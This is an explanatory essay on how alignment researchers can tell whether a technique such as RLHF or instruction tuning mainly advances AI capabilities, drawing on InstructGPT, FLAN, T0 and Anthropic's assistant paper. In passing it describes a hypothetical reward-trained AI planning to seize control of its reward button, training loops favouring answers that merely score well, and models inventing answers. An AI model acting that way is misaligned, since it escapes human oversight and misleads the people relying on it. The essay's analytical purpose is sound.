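# How alignment researchers can tell whether their own technique mainly advances AI capabilities

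## What it means for alignment work to advance capabilities

An alignment technique is a method for making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Capabilities are what the system can do across tasks, whatever its use. Researchers who worried about losing control of advanced AI developed several alignment techniques, which AI companies adopted partly because the techniques also improved their products. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. The AI researcher Richard Ngo wrote in *Defining alignment research* (2024) that RLHF makes language models both more obedient and better at carrying out tasks coherently. Alignment researchers disagree about whether such a side effect is a minor drawback, a benefit, or a reason not to have done the work.

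### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network (a web of simple connected units) that predicts text. Developers build it in stages, starting with pretraining, in which they feed the network an enormous amount of text. The network guesses each next piece, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its connections, called "weights", to make better guesses more likely. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review chaired by Yoshua Bengio and backed by 29 governments. The result is a base model, which holds a great deal of information but continues text rather than answering requests. Given the question "How do I reset my router?", it may well produce five more questions about routers, because web pages contain lists like that.

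Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect examples of good answers and train the model to imitate them. When the examples pair written instructions with good responses, the process is called instruction tuning.

Good examples take a lot of work to write, and people often find it easier to recognise a better answer than to compose one. So developers also build a reward model. Raters choose between two answers to the same request, and developers train a second model to give each answer a score that predicts those choices. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 per cent, and if A scores two points higher, it rises to about 88 per cent. The reward model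 can then score millions of answers that no human will read.

Reinforcement learning then uses these scores to train the language model. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. RLHF consists of the human comparisons, the reward model and this training loop. Because the score only approximates human judgement, the loop can also favour answers that score well but aren't good.

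Developers have since added two stages to training. Raschka, in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, describes "mid-training", a more specialised round of pretraining that comes just before post-training. The other is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a maths problem. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called it the new major stage of 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that since January 2025 capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. RLHF is part of post-training, so it belongs to a stage that now matters a good deal for capabilities.

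### Safer and more useful at once

If a chat assistant invents references, a lawyer who trusts it may cite a case that does not exist. A developer who stops it from inventing references makes it safer, because it misleads fewer people, and also more useful, because the lawyer can rely on it.

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a guide to judging how research affects existential risk, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) distinguish three ways a model can become more truthful: being right more often (accuracy), having the right degree of confidence in its answers (calibration), and asserting only what it believes (honesty). Because accuracy is a general capability, they advise researchers who want a clear safety gain to work on calibration and honesty instead.

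Suppose model A scores 60 on a safety test and 60 on a test of general ability. One researcher turns it into model B, which scores 70 and 60, and another turns it into model C, which scores 70 and 70. Both can report a ten-point safety gain. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the extra ten points of general ability in model C a capabilities externality, meaning a speed-up of general AI progress as a side effect of safety work. Model B is a case of differential progress, which means advancing safety relative to capabilities. Whether model C is safer overall is unclear, since a more capable model avoids some failures but can do more harm in others. Hendrycks and Mazeika do not think capabilities are bad in themselves, and expect humanity to need them eventually.

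Alignment and capabilities are not separate under one common meaning of "alignment", although the discussion so far assumes they are. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) distinguish three uses of the word in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*. For some researchers, a system is aligned when it reliably does the tasks people give it. For others, it must also avoid creating or worsening harmful social trends. For a third group, alignment means that a very powerful future system does not pursue ends its makers would reject, including taking control from them. Under the first meaning, aligning a model means improving how well it carries out tasks, so alignment work advances capabilities by definition.

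Fixing the invented references is progress for people who want reliable tools and for people worried about misinformation. Jha and colleagues note that a researcher worried about takeover may object to the fix because it makes the system more competent, unless specific countermeasures come with it. More competent systems are also not always more truthful. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, reasoning models that followed GPT-4.5, invented answers at higher rates than GPT-4.5 on one of the company's own tests.

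Here, "alignment" roughly means making or changing AI so that it meets intended behaviour, goals and values, as in the glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (lead writers Stephen Casper, Sören Mindermann and Oskar Galeev).

### Better, more profitable, or dangerous sooner

People who complain that an alignment technique "advanced capabilities" may mean that it made models better at tasks, that it attracted investment by making AI more profitable, or that it made dangerous AI arrive sooner. These claims need different evidence. A benchmark score is direct evidence only about task performance, but people often argue as if it also settled whether the technique made dangerous AI arrive sooner.

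A model can get better at a task without bringing dangerous AI any closer. As an example of supervised fine-tuning, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a general-purpose model that developers train further on a large collection of radiological images. If the model then reads scans better, it has not become better at planning, programming or AI research, and there is little reason to think that any laboratory will build a more powerful general system sooner because of it. Ngo calls such work applications research: it improves performance in a fairly narrow domain and is unlikely to generalise far. He thinks most machine-learning research is of this type, and counts it as neither alignment nor capabilities research.

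A technique can also make a model easier to sell without making it more capable, because customers hesitate to buy systems they cannot trust. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* describes concerns about reliability and security as leading bottlenecks to the adoption of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It presents progress on these concerns as both a safeguard and a way to enable innovation. Revenue from the most advanced models grew by more than 400 per cent in a year, and an alignment technique that removes a reason for distrust could plausibly add to it. That extra money brings dangerous AI sooner only if developers spend it on more capable systems, and only to the extent that they would not have raised it anyway.

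Whether a technique brings dangerous AI sooner also depends on whose AI is being considered. In distillation, developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Because the stronger model must already exist, distillation cannot directly push the frontier forward, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that it can speed the spread of advanced abilities to other developers. That spread should worry a researcher who fears misuse by many small groups, though it may matter little to one who fears the first system able to escape human control.

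### Why researchers disagree about the cost

Timelines are estimates of how long it will be until AI reaches a given level, usually one that could be dangerous. Shorter timelines leave less time for safety work. If nobody yet knows how to make a dangerous system safe, a technique that brings such a system a month closer gives everyone working on the problem one month less, including people who had no say in the technique. The Singapore agenda says that investment in capabilities still outpaces safety efforts, which makes the lost month harder to recover.

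Some researchers reply that they have to advance capabilities to study the problems that more capable systems will pose. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that many neglected safety problems can be studied now, and that the rest of the field will advance general capabilities without help, so safety researchers can wait and use the results. This is a good argument, but it also suggests that if so many others are advancing capabilities, one safety team's accidental contribution may make little difference.

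Christiano (2023), who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, takes a similar position in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He argues that safety researchers' incidental effect on progress should be small, because they are a small fraction of the field, they are not trying to speed it up, and extra people bring diminishing returns. He also thinks that slowing AI by refusing to make it do what people want would create an overhang, meaning unused room for quick progress. People would underestimate what AI could do, and change would come faster and more abruptly once they found out. He expects most of the effective safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to dangerous, so on his view losing a month early would matter much less than losing one late.

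Critics replied that ChatGPT's success showed Christiano had badly underrated the commercial effect of RLHF. His argument about the small share of safety research is a starting expectation, and he says himself that the details of a particular case can overturn it. He also wants each RLHF project to come with an argument that it helps with an important failure, rather than excusing RLHF research in general.

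This stems from a disagreement about how hard alignment is. Ngo observes that the harder people think it is, the more likely they are to regard most existing research as useless or harmful. He places Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, among those who think it is hardest. If a technique adds almost no safety, even a slight speed-up in capabilities outweighs its benefit. Two researchers can therefore agree on every measured effect of RLHF and still disagree about whether it does more good than harm.

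### Motive, effect and method

It would help to have a definition that sorted alignment research from capabilities research before the arguing started. There are several.

The simplest way to classify research is by its aim. The Singapore agenda covers technical research "focused on making AI more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, includes work that analyses the most probable ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe and which research could make one less likely. Classifying by aim is practical because researchers know their own aims far better than they know what their work will lead to in ten years.

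The aims of capabilities and alignment work can overlap. The essay *Capabilities ∩ alignment research* defines capabilities work as expanding what AI systems can do and alignment work as ensuring that they are safe, reliable and in keeping with human values. It urges capabilities researchers to take up alignment because alignment work can improve capabilities too, with RLHF as its main example. Sorting work by the researcher's motive gives odder results. A team that trains a more powerful model to study its safety would be doing alignment research, but a scientist who, purely out of curiosity, figures out how a neural network works internally would not, even if alignment researchers came to depend heavily on the findings. Motive also can't help researchers check their own work, because anyone who asks whether their alignment technique mainly advances capabilities already has the right motive.

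Sorting research by its effects directly addresses what matters. Hendrycks and Mazeika do this when they ask researchers to report a method's effect on general capabilities alongside its effect on safety. Ngo doubts that anyone can classify research this way, because important ideas tend to have many uses, which become apparent only as the work proceeds. Methods that help humans check AI output can catch misbehaviour, and developers will probably also use them to produce better training data. Tools for inspecting a model's internal workings can also draw more capable behaviour out of it.

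Ngo's own definition is therefore based on method. He asks whether the research concerns a model's average or worst-case behaviour, and whether it tries to make something work, study behaviour, or understand the cognition behind that behaviour. "Pessimistic case" falls between average and worst. The examples below are Ngo's, with short explanations added.

| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
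|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling (bigger models, more data) | RLHF | Adversarial robustness (withstanding inputs designed to cause failure) |
| Science of behaviour | Optimization science (how training algorithms work) | Scalable oversight (helping people judge work they could not judge alone) | AI control (preventing harm even from a misaligned model) |
| Science of cognition | Concept-based interpretability (finding human concepts inside a model) | Mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering its computations) | Agent foundations (mathematical theory of goal-directed agents) |

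Ngo treats capabilities research as whatever lies near the top left corner of a grid and alignment research as whatever lies near the bottom right, with a spectrum between them. RLHF is one cell from scaling and three from agent foundations, even though some people think of it as the standard alignment technique. Ngo concedes that the exact placement is subjective. A reviewer of the essay accepted the general direction but wanted further tests, such as whether a method still works when even a single failure is unacceptable. The reviewer reasoned that work towards the left is often enough to advance capabilities but unlikely to be enough to solve alignment.

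The table is a reasonable guide to choosing a field but a poor guide to the effects of a given technique. Agent foundations, one of Ngo's own examples, is in the corner of the table where the risk should be lowest. Yet the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which did much of the early work on agent foundations, kept that research secret because it thought the results might advance capabilities. Ngo's *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (2026) still lists "alignment research" among the field's vague or confused concepts.

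A researcher judging one technique doesn't need the label. Ngo's objection to sorting research by its effects is strongest for a whole field whose results lie in the future. It is weaker for a single method that already has a stated purpose, test scores and identifiable users, because the researcher can already examine at least some of its effects.

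## Stating what the technique is for and who else would use it

Researchers can judge a technique against its purpose only if someone wrote that purpose down. The first step is therefore to write a short statement, before the work starts, of which safety failure the technique addresses, how it will prevent that failure, and who else would want it. The researcher can still choose another project at that point, and a purpose written after the results are in will tend to fit those results.

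Suppose a team wants a medical chatbot to indicate when its answers are uncertain. If the team states the technique's purpose as "making AI more trustworthy," nearly any improvement would count. It would be better to write that the chatbot gives wrong drug doses as confidently as right ones, and that the team will reward it when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Anyone could later check whether the two match. Listing who else would use the technique is harder. A trading firm, for example, would also want a model with accurate confidence estimates, even if the firm didn't care about safety.

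### Two questions and a tree of technologies

Charlie Steiner (2023), in *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*, suggests starting by asking whether other people would also like to use the technique, and how they would use it apart from its value for alignment.

High demand for a technique doesn't by itself show that anyone is using it for a different purpose than its inventors intended. Steiner calls RLHF the prime example of a technique that other people want, because it lets a company steer AI towards tasks that are hard to specify. But most of those people use it much as its inventors intended, to get complicated human preferences into an AI.

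To work out where a use might lead, Steiner pictures research as a technology tree, like those in strategy games. Researchers unlock a technology faster if they already have more of what it depends on. At the far end of the tree are versions of superintelligent AI that go well and versions that go badly. Steiner assumes that the hastiest researchers will start building either kind as soon as they can, so the aim is for humanity to unlock a good one before a bad one.

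Whether a piece of research helps depends on what it leads to and on what other people, who may not share the researcher's aim, will do with it. In Steiner's game, some players want to unlock as much as possible out of curiosity, some want whatever makes money, and some rush towards the nearest superintelligence of either kind. A method that keeps AI working on unfamiliar inputs might do no harm if the next step is a better spam filter, but it could do great harm if it were the last missing part of a system that nobody can control.

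Nobody has a map of the real technology tree, so Steiner suggests sketching the part that one's own work might affect, then writing short stories about the work's intended use and its other uses.

People mean different things by "dual use", so the phrase is little help here. Nuclear technology is called dual-use because it can produce electricity or bombs. Many alignment researchers apply the term to anything that improves both alignment and capabilities, often judging by current systems. In Steiner's tree, a dual-use technology is an important prerequisite for both good and bad later technologies. A method that improves both alignment and capabilities in today's models, but isn't an important prerequisite for bad later technologies, would be dual-use to those researchers but not in the tree.

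### When alignment sells, and when a part of it does

Steiner describes alignment research as inherently dual-use. A very clever AI is useless if it doesn't do what its user wants, so anyone who directly improves alignment has also made something worth selling. He finds some comfort in this, since a method good enough to make a dangerous system feasible should also be good enough to help build a safe one.

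One of his examples shows why this is only partly reassuring. In it, an AI learns from a reward button pressed by a person. While the AI is weak, it earns presses by doing its tasks, and the product makes money. Once it is clever enough, it plans to take control of the button. The reward button would have made it profitable to build larger systems that plan and act in the world before anyone knew how to make such systems safe.

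Other research has what Steiner calls instrumental dual use, where the researcher works on a sub-problem that an alignment plan needs solved and that other people need solved too. His example is robustness, a system's ability to keep working on unusual inputs. An alignment researcher may want robustness so that a system's good behaviour doesn't break down in a new situation. Someone else can use the same result to make a model competent in new domains and ignore the rest of the alignment plan. Instrumental dual use doesn't offer the comfort that inherent dual use does, because a robust system need not be aligned.

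The two kinds can overlap. Steiner mentions AutoGPT, a program that splits a job into subtasks and hands them to GPT models. AutoGPT relies on those models to do each subtask faithfully, so the models' alignment becomes a component of a more capable system.

Steiner thinks the most important question about instrumental research is what it makes possible. He worries less about alignment work that makes existing products 5 per cent better than about work that helps create entirely new abilities unrelated to alignment. For example, a warehouse robot that drops fewer boxes improves on an existing product, whereas one that can work in any building without retraining would open up many further uses, including ones its makers never considered. The distinction is useful but not clean, since a series of 5 per cent improvements can also help fund larger models. A researcher may reply that others would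 develop the new ability anyway, but Steiner thinks far fewer people do comparable work than the size of the field suggests.

### Who receives the idea

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, argues that no technical advance in AI is safe in itself, because its safety depends on who receives it and what they choose to do with it. His examples come from central areas of alignment research. A person can ask an obedient AI to help write the code for an unsafe one, and a truthful AI will give true answers to someone who is building something dangerous.

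Critch expects nearly all alignment advances to shorten timelines, because companies quickly use any better way of making AI do what they want, in products and in their own programming tools. He doesn't conclude that researchers should stop. He thinks shorter timelines could make humanity safer in some situations, and he was glad that OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public so quickly. He advises researchers to think through how particular people will use a result.

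If people can misuse every advance, that advice doesn't help anyone choose between projects, because "someone could misuse this" is true of all of them. The advice becomes useful when the statement names who will receive the technique. Suppose a team builds a tool that detects when a model is hiding something. An outside inspector with the power to delay a release would use it to catch dangerous models. If only the company's training team has it, they may use it mainly to fix faults and ship sooner.

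Some unwanted users of a technique have no interest in more capable AI. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026), a position paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, matches current alignment methods with possible and actual cases of misuse for censorship and manipulation. Training that teaches a model to refuse questions about making a bomb can also teach it to refuse questions about a massacre that a government wants people to forget. A researcher who asks only whether a technique speeds up AI would overlook censors when listing who else might use it.

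### Anthropic's helpful, honest and harmless assistant

Anthropic's first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), is a good test of such a statement because it discusses both the purpose of the work and its possible misuses. The researchers set out to build a text assistant that is helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task and asks for more information when it needs some. An honest assistant gives accurate information, expresses the right degree of confidence, and is candid about its own abilities. A harmless assistant is not offensive or discriminatory, and it politely refuses to help with dangerous acts.

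The failure is the hardest part to fill in. The authors start from the problem that AI models "can be difficult to understand, predict, and control", which covers almost everything. They later add that models make things up and produce toxic text, which are more specific failures. They defend the breadth by arguing that a general assistant can fail in countless ways, so testers can try anything and researchers can compare many techniques in one setting. They share the worry that aligning extremely capable AI will be a different kind of problem. They propose establishing an "aligned baseline" with current models first, then studying whether the methods still work as models improve.

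The simplest method was to place a 4,600-word prompt before the user's request. The prompt contained 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate, and the model then continued the text as that assistant. Another method was to train models to behave as if the prompt were there, which saves the space it takes up.

They then compared reward models, which they call preference models, with training a model to imitate good answers. Reward models did much better when answers could be ranked from worse to better, as with summaries, but hardly better when answers were simply right or wrong. Reward models also needed fewer examples of the human judgements the researchers cared about when they were first trained on public data from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia.

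Some results suggest that the prompt worked as intended. Larger models wrote more toxic text without the prompt. Adding it reduced toxicity, and when the input was itself toxic, the reduction was greater in larger models. The larger models also did better on tests of harmlessness, although none of the 14 conversations showed the assistant refusing a harmful request. But the authors expected prompting to have serious limits. A model might only imitate an honest assistant, for instance by implying that it could book a flight.

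Readers disagreed about what this implied for the larger problem. One, who shared the paper on LessWrong, took the better results in larger models as evidence for a hopeful view, in which stronger AI understands human values better and needs only a little training to act on them. A commenter replied that Yudkowsky, despite his pessimism, would have predicted the same results. If optimists and pessimists expect the same outcome, it doesn't show who is right. A good statement should therefore include a result that would count against the technique.

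Askell and colleagues were unusually open about who else might use their work. Five years before the ICML position paper, they warned that people could use efficient alignment methods to build systems for "misinformation, censorship, or oppression". They also wrote that their comparisons of how methods improve with model size might help others advance capabilities "without regard for safety". They accepted this risk because they thought making AI systems safer requires knowing how and why those systems work.

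The paper barely mentions that a company could use its work to sell a chatbot. It comes closest in a remark that research may help make deployments possible. But helpfulness, the first of its three criteria, is what a customer pays for, so the assistant has inherent dual use in Steiner's sense. The paper's more efficient way to train reward models has instrumental dual use, because a developer can apply it to any quality that people can rank.

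On two tests of Python programming, the prompt made small models worse but the two largest models better. Some of the gain may have come from the wording of the prompted tests, which also presented each problem as a conversation in which the assistant said it had already tested its code and knew it was correct. Either way, a programmer with no interest in alignment would have had a reason to try it.

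### Ngo's objection

In *What just happened?* (2026), Ngo argues that Anthropic's researchers were inventing language assistants to have something to align, rather than making existing AI more helpful, honest and harmless. He finds it absurd that Anthropic described building the forerunner of Claude as tackling alignment directly. He cites *the void* (2025), an essay by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, which treats the assistant as a character that developers made up from a very thin description.

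He is largely right about the assistant. When Askell and colleagues asked people to compare models in conversation, they left out models with no prompt, because those would rarely have kept to the form of a dialogue. That form is now standard, and Anthropic explained in 2026 that developers build modern assistants by having a language model write the "Assistant" turns in a conversation with a user. The idea wasn't entirely new in 2021, since players of AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on GPT-2, were already writing prompts for a friendly and very helpful AI in 2020. The objection fits the toxicity results less well, because the underlying language models already existed and the prompt made their output less toxic.

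The best reply comes from Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, in the discussion under Ngo's essay. He was defending this style of research in general, not the 2021 paper in particular. Marks argues that researchers can't understand complicated methods if they skip the simple ones. In debate, for example, AI systems argue against each other and a person judges. If debate gave good results but nobody had studied ordinary human feedback, researchers wouldn't know whether the arguing had helped or only the human judgements. Marks also thinks that alignment progress will inevitably speed up commercial use, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. So speeding up commercial use doesn't by itself show that the work was a mistake.

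Ngo answered that researchers learn little by asking whether a method works, and that he would rather see them try to explain surprising behaviour. But even if Marks is right, his reason for studying a simple assistant doesn't justify leaving its invention out of the statement. An honest version in 2021 would have said that the team had to create the assistant before it could study its failures, and that every company hoping to sell a chatbot would want the method.

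### A template

Marks has a test for his own work: would it be good for all AI developers to know about it? If so, he has reason to believe that he isn't doing it mainly to put Anthropic ahead. The test can't show that faster progress everywhere would be safe, but it is quick, and it can be awkward to answer. Marks says that he now publishes less than he did, partly because some of his work makes models more commercially valuable. His question is the last line of this template, which should take up no more than a page:

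1. The technique should prevent … in …. That system already exists, or we would have to build it.
2. It works by …. We would conclude that it doesn't work if ….
3. The first people to use it will probably be …. We would not want … to have it.
4. Someone who cared nothing for safety would use it to ….
5. It would improve something people can already do, namely …, or make possible something nobody can do yet, namely ….
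6. We would, or would not, be glad for every AI developer to have it, because ….

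## Measuring what the technique adds: instruction tuning

To measure what a technique adds, researchers train one copy of a base model with it, leave another copy unchanged, and test both on tasks unrelated to the safety aim. If the technique is meant to make a medical chatbot sound only as confident as it is accurate, those tasks might be translation, programming and school mathematics. If the trained copy scores higher on them, the technique has a capabilities externality, and the difference in scores is a first estimate of its size.

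People often instead compare whichever models a company has released. In the discussion under Christiano's essay on RLHF, someone who had worked with OpenAI's models most days for about a year said the big jump in quality came between davinci, a plain language model, and text-davinci-002, a fine-tuned one. Another reader pointed out that davinci was GPT-3, while text-davinci-002 was built on the newer GPT-3.5. The jump therefore combined the effects of fine-tuning and a better base model, and we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed.

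OpenAI's experiments with InstructGPT avoid this problem. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 at three sizes (1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters) and compared the resulting models with the original GPT-3.

### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

The team wanted models that follow a user's intentions instead of making up facts, producing biased or toxic text, or ignoring instructions. It hired about 40 contractors as labellers after a screening test. Most of the requests they worked on were ones OpenAI's customers had typed into an earlier version of the model.

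In the first stage, the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 requests with good answers written by labellers. In the second stage, a labeller ranked between four and nine answers from the models for each of 33,000 requests. Four ranked answers give six pairs to compare and nine give 36, so the rankings contained between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. The team trained a 6-billion-parameter reward model on these comparisons. In the third stage, the team used that reward model for reinforcement learning on another 31,000 requests.

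This training took little computing power. For the largest model, the first stage took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the reinforcement learning took 60, compared with 3,640 for training GPT-3 itself. (A petaflop/s-day is a day of work at a million billion calculations per second.) The two stages together used about 1.8 per cent as much compute as training GPT-3, not counting the labellers' time.

### Which model the small one beat

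The paper's best-known result is that labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with no fine-tuning. This is easy to misread because the figure at the front of the paper uses a different 175-billion-parameter baseline. It scores every model by how often it beats a GPT-3 that had been through the first stage of training but not the reinforcement learning.

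The mix-up matters for any argument about RLHF because the small InstructGPT had been through all three training stages. Its win over plain GPT-3 therefore reflects training on the labellers' written answers as well as RLHF. If it had beaten the large fine-tuned model, RLHF alone would have made up for a hundredfold difference in size.

Ouyang and colleagues claim only that their model beat plain GPT-3. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) conclude from the points plotted in the figure that RLHF improved on supervised fine-tuning by more than a 130-fold increase in size would have. They may be reading the graph correctly, but anyone who needs this stronger claim should check the plotted scores, because Ouyang and colleagues' headline result doesn't support it.

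Comparing models that share a base shows more directly what RLHF added. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter fine-tuned model about 73 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. The largest InstructGPT beat plain GPT-3 of the same size 85 per cent of the time, but only 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included examples of instructions being followed.

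Two of the authors found that prompt in a competition in which each spent an hour experimenting with GPT-3. Davidson and colleagues read the figure as showing that the prompt raised GPT-3's score more than a 130-fold increase in size did. This makes the gains from training look less remarkable. A model that doesn't treat the user's text as a request will give poor answers at any size, so almost anything that fixes this will look much more effective than making the model larger.

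Christiano compared text-davinci-002 with its successor, text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning, and thought the difference between supervised fine-tuning and RLHF was real but modest. But OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 on the model answers that people rated highest, so both models had learned from human ratings. Comparing them measures the effect of the reinforcement learning step more than the effect of human feedback as a whole.

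One of Christiano's critics thought such comparisons missed the point, and cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which had behaved erratically in public. Some people in the discussion believed Microsoft had trained Sydney without RLHF, while others blamed its behavior on poor training data. Another participant guessed that RLHF helps only a little in producing good answers but more in avoiding terrible ones. If so, a test of ordinary questions would understate RLHF's value to a company worried about its reputation.

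### Truthfulness and toxicity

InstructGPT was more truthful than GPT-3 on most of the tests. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to draw out common misconceptions, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often. On tasks such as summarising, where answers should use only the supplied text, 21 per cent of InstructGPT's answers included made-up information, compared with 41 per cent of GPT-3's. The exception was the smallest InstructGPT, which did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than GPT-3 of the same size.

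With an instruction to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but the two were about the same without it. When the researchers asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias.

This makes sense because, during training, labellers put helpfulness first, even when a request might be harmful. They put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. The resulting model did what people asked, which made it safer with a well-meaning user but more dangerous with a malicious one. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI's announcement of the models, acknowledges that following instructions may make them easier to misuse.

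The model with only supervised fine-tuning was the least toxic, but its continuations fitted the original text worst and labellers liked it least. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it was writing very short or broken text. A model can score well on a toxicity test by writing very little, which is another reason to test safety and general ability together.

### The alignment tax and how OpenAI reduced it

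Reinforcement learning lowered the models' scores on SQuAD and DROP (answering questions about a passage), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues call this an alignment tax. They worried that large drops would lead people to use unaligned models that were more capable.

Their remedy was to keep reminding the model of its original training. During reinforcement learning, they maximised a combined score:

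reward − β × log(p_new / p_old) + γ × log(p_text)

The reward comes from the reward model. In the second term, p_new is the probability that the model now gives to its answer, and p_old is the probability that the supervised model would have given it. This term penalises the model for drifting away from the supervised model, which was its starting point. In the last term, p_text is the probability that the model gives to ordinary text from GPT-3's pretraining data, so the objective is higher when the model still predicts that text well. The researchers set the strength of these two terms with β and γ.

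Adding the pretraining term reduced the drops in score on every dataset without making labellers like the answers much less. The model scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag, so the tax there was negative, but it still scored lower on DROP, SQuAD and translation. Increasing β instead worked less well, because it lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores on DROP and SQuAD.

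A tax measured this way covers only the abilities someone chose to test. Ouyang and colleagues used SQuAD and DROP to study how strong the pretraining term should be, so recovery on those two datasets is weaker evidence about other abilities than recovery on tasks set aside until the end.

### FLAN and T0

Around the same time, researchers with no particular safety aim were also training models on instructions. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) at Google wanted to improve performance on "zero-shot" tasks, in which the model gets an instruction but no worked examples. They rewrote more than 60 existing datasets as instructions and trained a model on them, which they called FLAN. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) trained a model called T0, aiming for the same ability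 without a huge model.

| | FLAN | T0 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | September 2021 | October 2021 | Announcement in January 2022, paper in March |
| Aim | Better zero-shot performance | Better zero-shot performance without massive scale | Following users' intentions, with fewer falsehoods and less harm |
| Base model | LaMDA-PT, 137 billion parameters | A version of T5, 11 billion | GPT-3, up to 175 billion |
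| Training material | Existing datasets rewritten as instructions | Existing datasets with prompts from 36 contributors | Mostly customers' requests, with human answers and rankings |
| Result against GPT-3 | Better on 20 of 25 datasets | As good or better on 9 of 11 datasets | Labellers preferred the largest model 85 per cent of the time |

OpenAI had deployed an early InstructGPT, trained only on written answers, in January 2021. The alignment team was therefore the first to offer such a model to customers, although the other two groups published first.

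Both groups tested the technique's own effect. Wei and colleagues grouped their datasets by type of task and kept the whole group out of training when they tested on it. For example, to test whether FLAN could judge if one sentence follows from another, they trained it on translation, sentiment and other tasks, but none of that kind. On most datasets, FLAN did better than the same base model before tuning. Sanh and colleagues held out four types of task and found gains over their base model on all of them.

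FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when GPT-3 got no examples, but on only 10 when GPT-3 got a few. Researchers who want to know how much more a model can do after instruction tuning should therefore give the untuned copy the best prompt they can find. They may prefer the comparison without examples if they want to know what an ordinary user will notice.

Wei and colleagues also found that instruction tuning made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks but helped models of 68 billion or more. They suggested that learning the training tasks had used up the small models' capacity. A team that tests its technique only on a small model could therefore conclude that it harms capabilities when it would improve them in a larger one. The threshold isn't universal, since T0, which used a different kind of base model, gained from similar training at 11 billion parameters.

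FLAN improved little on tasks where instructions added nothing. It beat its base model on only three of seven tasks that amounted to finishing a sentence or paragraph. In another experiment, the researchers trained the model on inputs and outputs without instructions, and it did much worse on new tasks. Training on many tasks wasn't enough, because the model also had to learn what an instruction was.

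Ouyang and colleagues then fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 separately on the FLAN and T0 data. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 per cent of the time and to the T0 model 79 per cent of the time. The academic datasets consisted largely of tasks that a program can mark, such as classification and question answering. Such tasks made up only about 18 per cent of requests from OpenAI's customers, while about 57 per cent were for open-ended writing or brainstorming. The alignment team had trained InstructGPT on customers' requests, which were a better guide to a useful product than academic benchmarks were.

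### Liked more, scoring higher, or able to do something new

The InstructGPT results are strong evidence that people liked InstructGPT's answers more. But labellers can prefer an answer because it is polite, clear or on topic, so a small model whose answers they like could still be far behind a larger one in knowledge or reasoning. The blog post *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* took the results as evidence of more than preference when it told researchers interested purely in capabilities that the small InstructGPT model had "equal performance" to one with about a hundred times as many parameters.

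Davidson and colleagues found little or no improvement from GPT-3 to InstructGPT on most of the standard language benchmarks in the paper. The main exceptions were TruthfulQA and two summarisation tests.

In another example, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested whether models could remove offensive words from a sentence when given feedback on what to change. At 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 succeeded 38.5 per cent of the time and InstructGPT 35.6 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. At about 6.7 billion, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3, succeeding 5.4 per cent of the time compared with 8.7 per cent. Model size mattered far more than instruction tuning, even on an instruction-following task that seems ideal for InstructGPT.

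The evidence that InstructGPT could do something new is weaker still. It could follow instructions in French and answer questions about computer code, although its fine-tuning data contained little of either. Ouyang and colleagues found this encouraging, but they note that GPT-3 could also do these things with more careful prompting. In one of their examples, GPT-3 was asked what a list in a short program was for and answered correctly about half the time, so the fine-tuning made an existing ability more dependable.

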